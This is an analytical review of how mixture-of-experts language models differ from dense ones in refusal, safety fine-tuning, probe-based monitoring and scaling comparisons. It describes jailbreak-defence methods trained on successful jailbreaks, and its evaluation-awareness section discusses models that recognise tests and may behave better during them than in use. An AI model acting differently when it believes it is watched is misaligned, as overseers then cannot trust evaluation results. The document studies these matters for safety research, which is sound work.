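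Herbst and colleagues found that probes using a single neuron often scored close to perfect on experts and much worse on dense layers. The gap shrank as the probes used more neurons, up to 64. Sparser models also had cleaner neurons, with Qwen3-30B-A3B ahead of Mixtral. Most of the comparisons matched models on active parameters, so the sparse models had far more parameters in total. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers compared the sparse OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total, and OLMoE still scored clearly higher.

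Some of this advantage probably comes from the test. For each feature, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of a sparse one. Based on the dimensions they published, OLMoE has about 1.05 million feed-forward neurons and OLMo-7B has about 350,000, so the sparse model has about three times as many candidate neurons even at equal total parameters.

Each expert's probes also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Their score was F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that have the feature with the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags. On a balanced set, a probe that flags every token gets an F1 of 0.67. If 95% of the tokens reaching an expert have the feature, the same probe gets 0.97. Unless the classes were rebalanced after this filtering, a high score could reflect the router's sorting rather than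 a neuron that responds cleanly to the feature. That sorting would still be a kind of specialisation, but the score would be weak evidence about what happens inside the expert.

Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text on which each had the largest effect. Another model used the descriptions to pick out new examples, with an F1 above 0.8 for most experts. One expert closes LaTeX brackets, one completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects, which would explain why Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral.

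None of the 58 features concerns safety, and closing a bracket is very different from judging whether a request is harmful. The descriptions can also be misleading. One expert's label described the endings of brand names and technical terms, but the expert actually responded to text that follows prefixes such as "up" and "off".

### Structure that crosses expert boundaries

An expert may also be the wrong unit to study. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual neurons in six sparse models by how much each contributes to its layer's output:

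$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\, a_t)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, and $p_t$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the expert doesn't run. $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the output per unit of activity.

The researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for nine kinds of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Neurons chosen at random would overlap by about 6%. So models use different neurons for different kinds of text, but many neurons are shared.

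These neurons are concentrated in some experts, but those experts also contain other neurons. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of neurons for a subject, the tenth of experts with the most of them held 53–84%. When they kept the top 12.5%, the share was 36–62%. Most experts therefore contain neurons for several subjects, but more for some than for others, which is why one study can find subject specialists and another can find none.

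Which neurons rank highest also depends on the form of the text. For the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same form. Calibration tests are often multiple-choice, while refusal tests need free-form replies, so an expert that matters in one kind of test may matter much less in the other.

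Zhou and colleagues found that post-training, where models mostly learn to refuse, left the ranking of neurons almost unchanged. The main shift came when a base model was first fine-tuned on example answers, and even then the rank correlation was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella. This is evidence against the idea that post-training builds a separate refusal module, but it is weak because they ranked the neurons on ordinary text rather than on harmful requests.

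### Three defences built on concentration

Several recent training methods are based on the view that safe behaviour depends on particular parts of a sparse model. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to spread safe behaviour over more experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RASA, which retrains the experts most involved in failures. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains only the shared experts, which run on every token.

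| Method | What it measures | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| MESA | How often each expert runs on safety-related and general prompts | Experts in the upper-middle ranks, and the router |
| RASA | How much more often each expert runs on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions that the model refuses | The experts with the largest differences, then the router |
| SEAL | The share of neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts | Shared experts only |

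Sun and colleagues found that safety-related prompts use a narrower set of experts than general prompts do. Disabling the experts most active on safety prompts also reduced safety more than disabling random ones in most of their tests. Their method nevertheless avoids training the busiest experts, which have little left to learn, and the least used ones, where small changes damage general ability. It gives each expert a cost

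$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2}$$

where $f$ is the expert's rank by use, from 0 for the busiest to 100 for the idlest, and $\alpha$ is a constant that softens the penalty on the busiest. The cost is lowest at $f = (100 - 2\alpha)/3$. With the values that the researchers chose, that is a fifth of the way down the ranking for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and just over a quarter of the way down for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method also takes account of how often the model already uses each expert, and trains the router to keep its original choices on general prompts.

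| Model | Version | Safe replies to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Original | 43.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 90.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 75.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 97.7% | 96.4% |

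These are large gains, although graduate-level science scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. It is less clear that spreading safety across experts caused the gains, because MESA also updates fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning and holds the router steady, and either could protect arithmetic. We also can't tell whether the collapse in arithmetic is related to experts without a dense model that went through the same fine-tuning.

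RASA pairs each successful jailbreak with a plain version of the same request that the model refuses. For each expert, Liang and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta = P(\text{runs} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{runs} \mid \text{plain request})$$

They freeze the router and train the experts with the highest $\Delta$ to refuse. They then freeze the experts and train the router to route the jailbreak like the plain request, and repeat the two steps. After training on three kinds of jailbreak, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to 100% of the test jailbreaks of those kinds, up from 4–9%. It also refused 24% of harmless requests that sound risky, up from 5%.

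To support the claim that the chosen experts matter, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in the trained OLMoE. The share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%, whereas restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%. But RASA had trained only the chosen experts, so restoring them undid nearly all the expert training, while most of the random experts had never changed. The test shows which experts hold the repair, but these may not be the experts that handled refusal before it.

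In OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts each, training selected between 234 and 265 experts. All were in the first six layers, where they made up 61–69% of the experts. Elsewhere the paper gives the selected share as 10–15% of experts per layer, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The selection seems to be concentrated in early layers, which dense models also have, more than in a few experts.

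SEAL's measurements point away from a special role for shared experts. In four models, safety-related neurons were somewhat less dense in shared experts than in routed ones, at between 63% and 89% of the routed density. Yet training the shared experts alone, which meant adding at most 0.25% to the model's weights, reduced compliance with plain harmful requests in all four models:

| Model | Original | After SEAL |
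|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, a variant of SEAL lowered the rate to 13.1%, while similar training of three routed experts, with about as many trainable weights, lowered it only to 22.2%. This difference could arise because a shared expert is trained on every token and a routed expert on only a fraction of them, even if the two kinds of expert do the same thing.

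Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has very small shared experts, was an exception in one respect. When Meng and colleagues disabled safety-related neurons in its routed experts, the SEAL version complied with 13.2% of harmful requests and the original with 5.9%. Much of this model's refusal therefore seems to depend on its routed experts.

MESA, RASA and SEAL train different parts of the model, and all three make refusal much more reliable. Because several parts can be trained to produce refusals, we can't infer from a successful repair which parts are responsible for refusal.

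### When fine-tuning works through the router

One of RASA's experiments suggests that safety fine-tuning can work partly by changing a model's routing, which can't happen in a dense model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights for safety in the ordinary way, after which 99–100% of its replies to jailbreaks were harmless. When they made the tuned model use the original model's routing while it read the prompt, the share fell to 54–61%. This removed between half and three quarters of the improvement over the untuned model.

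Ordinary safety training may partly work by sending harmful requests to different experts, leaving the original ones less changed. This could make the training easier to undo. The estimate of this effect is probably too high, though, because restoring the old routing uses the tuned experts in combinations they were not trained for. RASA's fall of only four to six points under the same test is not a clean comparison either, because RASA had barely changed the routing, so restoring it made little difference.

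Dense models, which have no router, can also learn to refuse in a shallow way. The experiment shows one way safety training can be fragile in a sparse model, but it does not show that safety training lasts better in a dense model.

### Topic can look like safety

A rival account comes from *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that routing depends far more on a request's topic than on harmful intent or on whether the model refuses. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) concludes that refusal is spread unevenly across a model and that routing statistics don't reliably show where it is.

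This account can explain much of the evidence for concentration. Harmful prompts in test sets mostly cover a few subjects, such as weapons, fraud and malware, while general prompts cover a much wider range. Harmful prompts would therefore use fewer experts even if those experts only handled the subjects and had no part in refusing. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of clustering for mathematics and medicine, where safety isn't involved. A better baseline for MESA's measurement would be harmless questions about the same subjects, such as how a bank detects fraud.

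RASA largely avoids this problem because both prompts in a pair make the same request. But the prompts are worded differently, so the experts RASA finds may be responding to the wording that disguises the request. Such a response would be most likely in early layers, because a token's vector there still mostly reflects the token itself and its near neighbours.

The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem, because refusal could depend heavily on a few components for any one subject, and those components could differ between subjects. A model might then refuse requests about weapons reliably and requests about fraud only some of the time, and an average over all subjects would not show this difference.

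### Experts on true and false answers

Routing also differs between true and false answers. Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, counted how often each expert ran while four families of sparse model answered questions from three datasets. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly under normal instructions and incorrectly when told to give false answers. In the higher layers, the models used noticeably different experts for the true and false answers.

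The false answers contain different words and follow different instructions from the true ones, which is a simpler explanation for this difference than a division between truthful and untruthful experts. Routers choose experts from a vector that reflects both the words and the instructions, so the chosen experts would differ even if none of them affected truthfulness. Vectors in the higher layers are also closest to the model's choice of next word, so differences between the answers should be largest there. A model that gives a false answer on request may well be able to give the true one, so these answers are a poor substitute for errors made without such a request.

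Fang and colleagues also built a decoding method on their finding. At the final layer, it uses experts' confidence and agreement with one another to separate a reliable group from the rest, then favours words that the reliable group scores highly and the rest do not. With Qwen-MoE, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 77.5% on HellaSwag, but only from 61.8% to 62.3% on StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning. So the differences between experts' outputs carry information about the right answer.

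But the routing weights were a poor guide to which experts to rely on. Grouping experts by routing weight instead gave 57.3% accuracy on HellaSwag, no better than ordinary decoding. If the router sent questions to truthful experts when the model answered truthfully, grouping by its weights should have worked much better. The routing difference therefore looks more like a result of the different answers than a cause of them. A direct test would keep the question and instructions the same, swap in the routing from a false answer, and check whether the model starts making mistakes.

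### What each mechanism predicts

The four mechanisms make different predictions, which gives another way to judge them:

| Mechanism | Calibration | Consistency | Refusal | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of refusal | No effect | Refusals vary more than other answers | Disguised requests succeed more often than in a dense model | Damage depends on whether the new data uses the key experts |
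| Separation of skills | More uneven across subjects | Stable when a rewording keeps the subject | Uneven across subjects | Narrow training does less general harm |
| Extra stored knowledge | Fewer confident errors on facts, perhaps more guesses about obscure ones | Steadier answers on known facts | Little effect on how often the model refuses, but more detailed help when it complies | Faster memorising of small datasets |
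| Unstable routing | Little effect on average, perhaps some overconfidence | More variation between runs | Borderline requests flip more often | Repeated training runs differ more |

So far, little evidence supports the prediction that concentrating refusal in a few experts makes sparse models more vulnerable to disguised requests. In Fang's loosely matched comparison, the sparse Qwen3 model resisted adversarial prompts better than the dense one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the effect of running fewer experts from that of smaller weights, and found that running fewer experts increased harmful replies in only one of three models. However, they dropped the experts with the lowest router scores, so the ones most important for refusal may have remained. In Chen and colleagues' MoE-RBench, results on unfamiliar text changed with the load-balancing penalty. These results show that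 routing can affect robustness, but they don't concern refusal.

Separation of skills is a slightly better explanation. It fits the smaller loss of alignment after plain mathematics training, a result that came mostly from the Qwen3 pair, but not the broad misalignment that appeared in the sparse DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B after training on insecure code. Experts don't contain the effects of narrow training, and there is no reason to expect them to, because different kinds of text share 15–24% of their most important neurons and every token passes through the attention layers. Calibration shows no sign of separation either. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the sparse Qwen3 model's calibration error varied slightly less from task to task than the dense model's did.

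Extra stored knowledge fits the most observations. It accounts for the sparse models' better factual recall, for calibration errors that fall as accuracy rises, and perhaps for the greater overfitting to repeated text. It would also explain the tentative link between emergent misalignment and total parameters. But this has little to do with routing. A dense model that stored as much knowledge should behave the same way, so these differences should mostly disappear when the models are matched on knowledge. Extra guessing about obscure facts may be an exception, but this is untested.

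Unstable routing has the best causal evidence of the four, but that evidence doesn't show an effect on behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' test, holding the experts fixed removed most of the sparse model's extra variation in token probabilities. Verma found no difference in replies between closely matched Qwen3 models, but used only one prompt. Nobody seems to have counted how often borderline refusals flip in a matched sparse and dense pair. Dense models are overconfident too, so unstable routing can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

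### The missing dense control

If disabling one expert in a sparse model stopped it from refusing, that would show only that refusal depends on a small part of this model, not that sparsity had made refusal fragile. Refusal in a dense model may depend on an equally small part, but researchers are less likely to notice because a dense layer isn't divided into labelled blocks. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work, not specific to sparse models, that ties safe behaviour to particular neurons or layers, and they say safety-related neurons usually make up 1–3% of a layer.

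The control is to run the same test on a dense model of matched capability, using blocks of neurons in place of experts. Researchers would rank the dense model's neurons with the measure they used on the sparse one. The formula from Zhou and colleagues would work, with the routing weight $p_t$ set to 1 and harmful requests as the text. The researchers would then disable the top-ranked block, and separately random blocks of the same size, and record how this affects refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and accuracy on ordinary tasks.

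The test should use two block sizes in the dense model, because an expert's share of a layer can be measured in two ways. One expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, which is an eighth of the neurons a layer uses for each token but under 1% of those it stores. In the dense Qwen3-4B, whose layers have 9,728 neurons, the equivalent blocks would have 1,216 and 76 neurons. The larger block could easily contain everything that matters for refusal when the smaller one doesn't.

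An even closer comparison would take a dense model and a sparse model converted from it, and give both the same extra training and the same safety training. If disabling a matched block damaged refusal equally in both, the concentration would be a general feature of language models. If the damage were reliably greater in the converted model, and grew with sparsity across several such pairs, there would be good reason to attribute the difference to the experts.

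## How should evaluations compare sparse and dense models by size?

Few evaluators run controls like these. More often they test a range of models, plot a safety score against model size, and look for a trend or outliers. A dense model has one obvious size to plot, but a sparse model has at least two, including its total and active parameter counts, which can differ by a factor of ten.

### One model in two places

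Suppose, with invented numbers, that a family has three dense models and one MoE, and an evaluator measures how often each gives a harmful answer to adversarial requests:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 20.0% |
| Dense 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16.0% |
| Dense 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 10.2% |
| MoE | 30 billion | 3 billion | 11.0% |

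Among the dense models, each doubling of size cuts the rate of harmful answers by a fifth. On that trend, a dense 3B model would give harmful answers 21.9% of the time and a dense 30B model 10.5%. The MoE looks unusually safe if the evaluator plots it at its active size, where its rate is half the expected one, but it looks ordinary at its total size.

The choice can also distort what the plot shows about dense models. If the evaluator fits one straight line through several points, with both axes logarithmic, the results are:

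| Points in the fit | Fall in harmful answers per doubling | Forecast for a dense 128B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models only | 20% | 6.6% |
| Dense models and the MoE at 3B | 9% | 9.4% |
| Dense models and the MoE at 30B | 19% | 6.8% |

Plotting the MoE at 3B makes safety seem to improve with size only half as fast as it really does. It also makes the dense 4B model look unusually harmful, because the line now passes through 15% at that size.

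Total parameters work well here only because the invented MoE behaves like a dense model of nearly its total size. If it had given harmful answers 21% of the time, active parameters would have worked well and total parameters badly. An evaluator can't know in advance which count will work, so it is safer to fit the line to the dense models alone and then see where the sparse model falls.

Plotting models by active parameters also hides large differences between sparse models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* includes ten MoEs that each use 82 million parameters per token but store from 93 to 765 million, and all ten would fall on the same vertical line. Even active and total parameters together don't identify a design. One of the ten runs four of eight experts and another runs 32 of 64 smaller ones, yet they have the same active and total counts.

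### A size law for safety probes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the best data on where sparse models fall. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models with little compute, but each new model needs its own probe. Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe would work before anyone trained it.

The researchers built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples, on subjects such as truth, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't succeed by reacting to the general topic or style of a sentence. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps.

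Wu and Wei measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. With enough labels, the error of dense models followed a power law:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the predicted error at one billion, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the error on the truth data fell from 0.18 to 0.056. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.22, so each doubling of size cut the error by 14%.

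The main results cover 20 dense base models from five families. Error fell with size for every family on every task, but at very different rates. On the truth data, doubling model size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 and by only 7% in Ministral-3. A single trend line through all the families would therefore misplace many of the dense models, even before sparse models are added.

Estimating the slope also requires a wide range of model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value suggested that larger models were worse. When they used four neighbouring sizes, $\alpha$ ranged only from 0.17 to 0.25.

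These figures come from a probe that reads every layer and every token. Wu and Wei also tested five sparse base models, using a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token, on the truth data with a million labels:

| Sparse model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Measured error | Dense line at active size | Dense line at total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7 billion | 3 billion | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
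| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8 billion | 4 billion | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.056 |
| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 48 billion | 3 billion | 0.092 | No dense family | No dense family |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.058 | No dense family | No dense family |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 0.070 | No dense family | No dense family |

The Qwen and Gemma models each have an error between the values that the trend line for dense models gives for their active and total sizes. They would therefore look unusually easy to monitor if compared with dense models by active size, but unusually hard if compared by total size.

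The other three models show that size alone is a poor predictor of error across families. Kimi-Linear has the most parameters of the five and the highest error. The two Nemotron models have the same nominal parameter counts, but the newer one's error is a fifth higher.

### Calculating an effective size

A sparse model's effective size is the size of the dense model in the same family that would get the same score. If the dense models follow the power law, we can put the sparse model's error $E_s$ into it and solve for $N$:

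$$N_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{A}{E_s}\right)^{1/\alpha} = N_{\text{total}}\left(\frac{E(N_{\text{total}})}{E_s}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The second form is convenient because it uses the dense line's value at the total size instead of $A$. With this probe, $\alpha$ is 0.468 for Qwen3.5, so the calculation for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 34.7 \times \left(\frac{0.028}{0.044}\right)^{1/0.468} \approx 34.7 \times 0.38 \approx 13 \text{ billion}$$

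For Gemma-4 26B-A4B, where $\alpha$ is 0.457, the result is about 15 billion.

Wu and Wei describe both models as nearer their total size than their active size, which is true on the logarithmic scale of their plot. On a linear scale, the Qwen model's 13 billion is closer to its 3 billion active parameters than to its 34.7 billion total. The active count is too low by a factor of more than four, and the total count is too high by a factor of about 2.6.

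The estimate of 13 billion parameters is rough. The largest dense Qwen3.5 base model in the fit has 9 billion parameters, so the line is extrapolated beyond that size. The dense models' own errors also differ from the line by up to 0.012. If the sparse model's error were off by that much in either direction, its effective size could be anywhere from about 8 to 26 billion. The only check on the extrapolation is the post-trained dense Qwen3.5-27B, whose error of 0.036 is close to the line's 0.032. But post-training lowered the error in the two families where Wu and Wei compared base and post-trained models directly, so the 27B base model might be further from the line.

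The Gemma estimate needs no extrapolation, since the dense models include a 12B and a 31B, but these models deviate from their line by up to 0.018. A dense model's size can also differ from what its name suggests. The smallest is called E2B, but Wu and Wei give a ratio of 6.1 between the largest and smallest Gemma models, which implies about 5 billion parameters for E2B. Their count includes the vocabulary tables, and the name presumably excludes some stored weights.

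So the finding is based on two sparse models, one task and one kind of probe. Wu and Wei leave open which parameter count the law should use for a sparse model.

### Why a small error in the score matters

The formula raises the ratio of errors to the power $1/\alpha$, which magnifies any inaccuracy in the measured rate. In the invented family, $\alpha$ is 0.32 and the MoE's 11.0% corresponds to an effective size of about 26 billion. With 500 requests, the 95% margin on that rate would be about ±2.7 percentage points, and the effective size could be anywhere from 13 to 62 billion. With 5,000 requests, the range would still be 20 to 33 billion, even if the dense line were known exactly.

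A given change in error shifts the effective size more when the dense line is flatter. For Ministral-3, the last-token probe gives an $\alpha$ of only 0.055, so a 10% change in error would change the effective size almost sixfold. An effective size would be nearly meaningless there, but it would hardly be needed, because a behaviour that barely changes with size can be compared directly.

### No fixed conversion

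The geometric mean of a sparse model's total and active parameter counts, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, could serve as its effective size. It is about 10 billion for both the Qwen and Gemma models, somewhat below the estimates of 13 and 15 billion. The gap is well within the uncertainty, so the geometric mean might be adequate for truth probes.

A single dense-equivalent size would not work for every comparison. On ordinary benchmarks, Qwen3-30B-A3B's nearest dense match varied from under 8B to almost 32B, and factual recall seems to follow total parameters. There is no reason to expect refusal or calibration to follow whichever measure of size an evaluator chooses.

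Effective size also depends on the length of training. In *Slicing and Dicing*, small MoEs performed worse than dense models of equal active size after short training but better after longer training, so their effective size rose from below their active parameter count to above it.

Theoretical work supports comparing models by active parameters under some conditions. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a power law in which prediction error falls as active parameters increase, provided the model is small relative to its training data and the overhead of learning to route is also small. This doesn't contradict Wu and Wei, because the theory concerns how well a model learns a function, while a probe measures how easily a simple classifier can read information from the model's activations. The two could well scale with different parameter counts.

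### Evaluation awareness

An effective size only makes sense if a behaviour follows a trend with size in dense models, and some behaviours may not. Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, follows such a trend. Evaluation awareness may also distort other safety scores, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use.

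Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. They used 203 prompts, each with two contrasting answers, one implying a test and the other ordinary use. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer as a direction. They then measured how well position along that direction separated tests from ordinary requests in 400 other prompts. Each model's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. The scores rose with size between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters.

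Chaudhary and colleagues say as a limitation that MoE models make it difficult to establish consistent trends, but their plot includes one, gpt-oss-20b, at its total size of 20 billion parameters. At its active size of 3.6 billion, it would move left by nearly a third of the plot's width, from the largest models to the middle of the range. It was the only model from its family, so they could not compare it with a related dense model to see which position was better. Its vertical position was also uncertain, because its score was substantially higher with the default chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message starts and ends) than with two alternatives.

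The evidence for the law is weaker than the stated total of 15 models suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models from the main analysis because they suspected that earlier exposure to test data explained why these models' scores did not rise with size. They name only ten models in the other four families: five from Gemma 3, two each from Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and gpt-oss-20b. Three of the four families therefore have only one or two sizes, and Wu and Wei's results show how unreliable a slope from two sizes can be.

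Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test on 11 dense models with more sizes per family. The AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 were:

| Dense Qwen 2.5 model | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the best layer | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.690 | 0.754 | 0.730 |

In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell with size, from 0.756 for the 2B model to 0.660 for the 9B model and 0.586 for the 27B model. Asking the models directly gave the same order. The 2B model correctly classified 77% of the prompts as tests or ordinary use, while the 27B model classified 51% correctly, about what guessing would give. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

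With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.025, so Qwen's small fall from 14B to 32B could be chance, but the drop of 0.10 from 3B to 7B probably isn't. Manek didn't test Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1, so the original trend may hold in those families, but it doesn't hold in every family.

The two studies have very different implications for plotting models by size. If Chaudhary and colleagues are right, a sparse model has an effective size for evaluation awareness, and an evaluator could find it by testing enough dense models from the same family. On Manek's figures, a sparse Qwen 2.5 model with an AUROC of 0.74 would match a dense model in each of four size ranges (0.5B–1.5B, 3B–7B, 7B–14B and 14B–32B). It would have no single effective size, whichever parameter count the evaluator used, so the evaluator would have to compare it directly with a dense model of matched capability.

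A comparison that uses probes should search every layer of both models. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer for probing was close to the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B, but in the first few layers at 14B and 32B. If a sparse and a dense model are probed at one fixed depth, they could therefore appear to differ only because they represent the information at different depths.

### Models of undisclosed size

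Evaluators can't compare most closed models by size, because the developers publish neither total nor active parameter counts. In the comments on *my picture of the present in ai*, a LessWrong post, one reader estimated from the memory of the chips involved that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion total parameters. Another questioned the assumption that such models activate about one parameter in eight, since the open-weight Kimi K2 activates about one in thirty. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, these ratios give 1.25 trillion and 0.33 trillion active parameters. In the invented family, that difference alone would change the expected rate of harmful answers by about a third.

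A model's active parameter count can't be worked out from its training compute alone. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. At six operations per active parameter per token, that limit would allow 100 billion active parameters and 167 trillion tokens, or 500 billion and 33 trillion. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure also includes reinforcement learning. The amount of compute used for pretraining is therefore unknown as well.

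The disclosure accompanied an argument about how to measure progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

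The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures behind this point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On a plot of safety against loss, GPT-4.5 would appear the strongest of the four models, although two of the others score higher on the index. GPT-4o and o3 would almost overlap. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

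Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they measure it on different text, and developers can manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but be nearly as useful.

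Kaplan, writing about when developers should slow down, proposes tracking the measured capability of finished models alongside loss. The idea also suits plots that compare the safety of sparse and dense models. Evaluators can measure the capability of any model they can run, whether it is open or closed, sparse or dense. Plotting safety results against capability also comes closer to testing whether the two architectures differ when they are equally capable.

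Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If so, the slope of a safety trend plotted against a capability index is hard to interpret, since a five-point gain may mean more at one end of the index than at the other. Matching is less affected because it only requires two models to score the same. But matching on a combined index, or on any single score, can't replace matching on knowledge and reasoning separately.

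Kaplan's article also contains a safety comparison that uses no parameter counts. The four Claude models it compares went through post-training together, which removes one of the largest confounds. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. According to 机器之心, the scores improved with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness. Some of the apparent improvement may come from stronger models being better at recognising the test, and the same could be true of any plot on which larger models look safer.

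### What to report

Evaluators should report both total and active parameter counts and explain what they include. Wu and Wei count the vocabulary tables, while *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves them out. For gpt-oss-20b, the active count is about 4.2 billion with these tables and 3.0 billion without them. Evaluators should also report the number of experts and how many run per token. The clearest way to plot a sparse model is to draw it at both sizes and join the two points with a line, as Wu and Wei do.

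Any trend line should come from dense models in one family, ideally at least four sizes covering a tenfold range. Only three of the five families that Wu and Wei used for their main results (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4) had four or more dense base models. When a family has fewer, comparing one sparse model with one dense model, matched on named knowledge and reasoning tasks, is more trustworthy than fitting a line.

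Evaluators should calculate effective size separately for each behaviour and give a range that reflects both sampling error and how far the dense models' scores fall from the fitted line. If the dense scores rise over some sizes and fall over others, evaluators should report that there is no effective size.

Scores also vary between runs and with how the server batches requests, so evaluators should repeat each test and publish the spread. They should record the numerical precision, the software, the number of active experts, the chat template, the temperature and whether reasoning was on. Without these details, another team running the same weights could get a different effective size.

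A full entry for the invented MoE might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size | 30 billion total, 3 billion active, including vocabulary tables |
| Experts | 128 per layer, 8 per token |
| Dense models in the fit | 4B, 8B and 32B from the same family, with the same post-training |
| Match on trivia | Dense 28B |
| Match on mathematics | Dense 9B |
| Harmful answers | 11.0% of 5,000 adversarial requests; 10.6% to 11.5% over five runs |
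| Effective size for harmful answers | 26 billion (20 to 33 billion from sampling error alone) |
| Settings | 16-bit weights, default experts and chat template, temperature zero, reasoning off |

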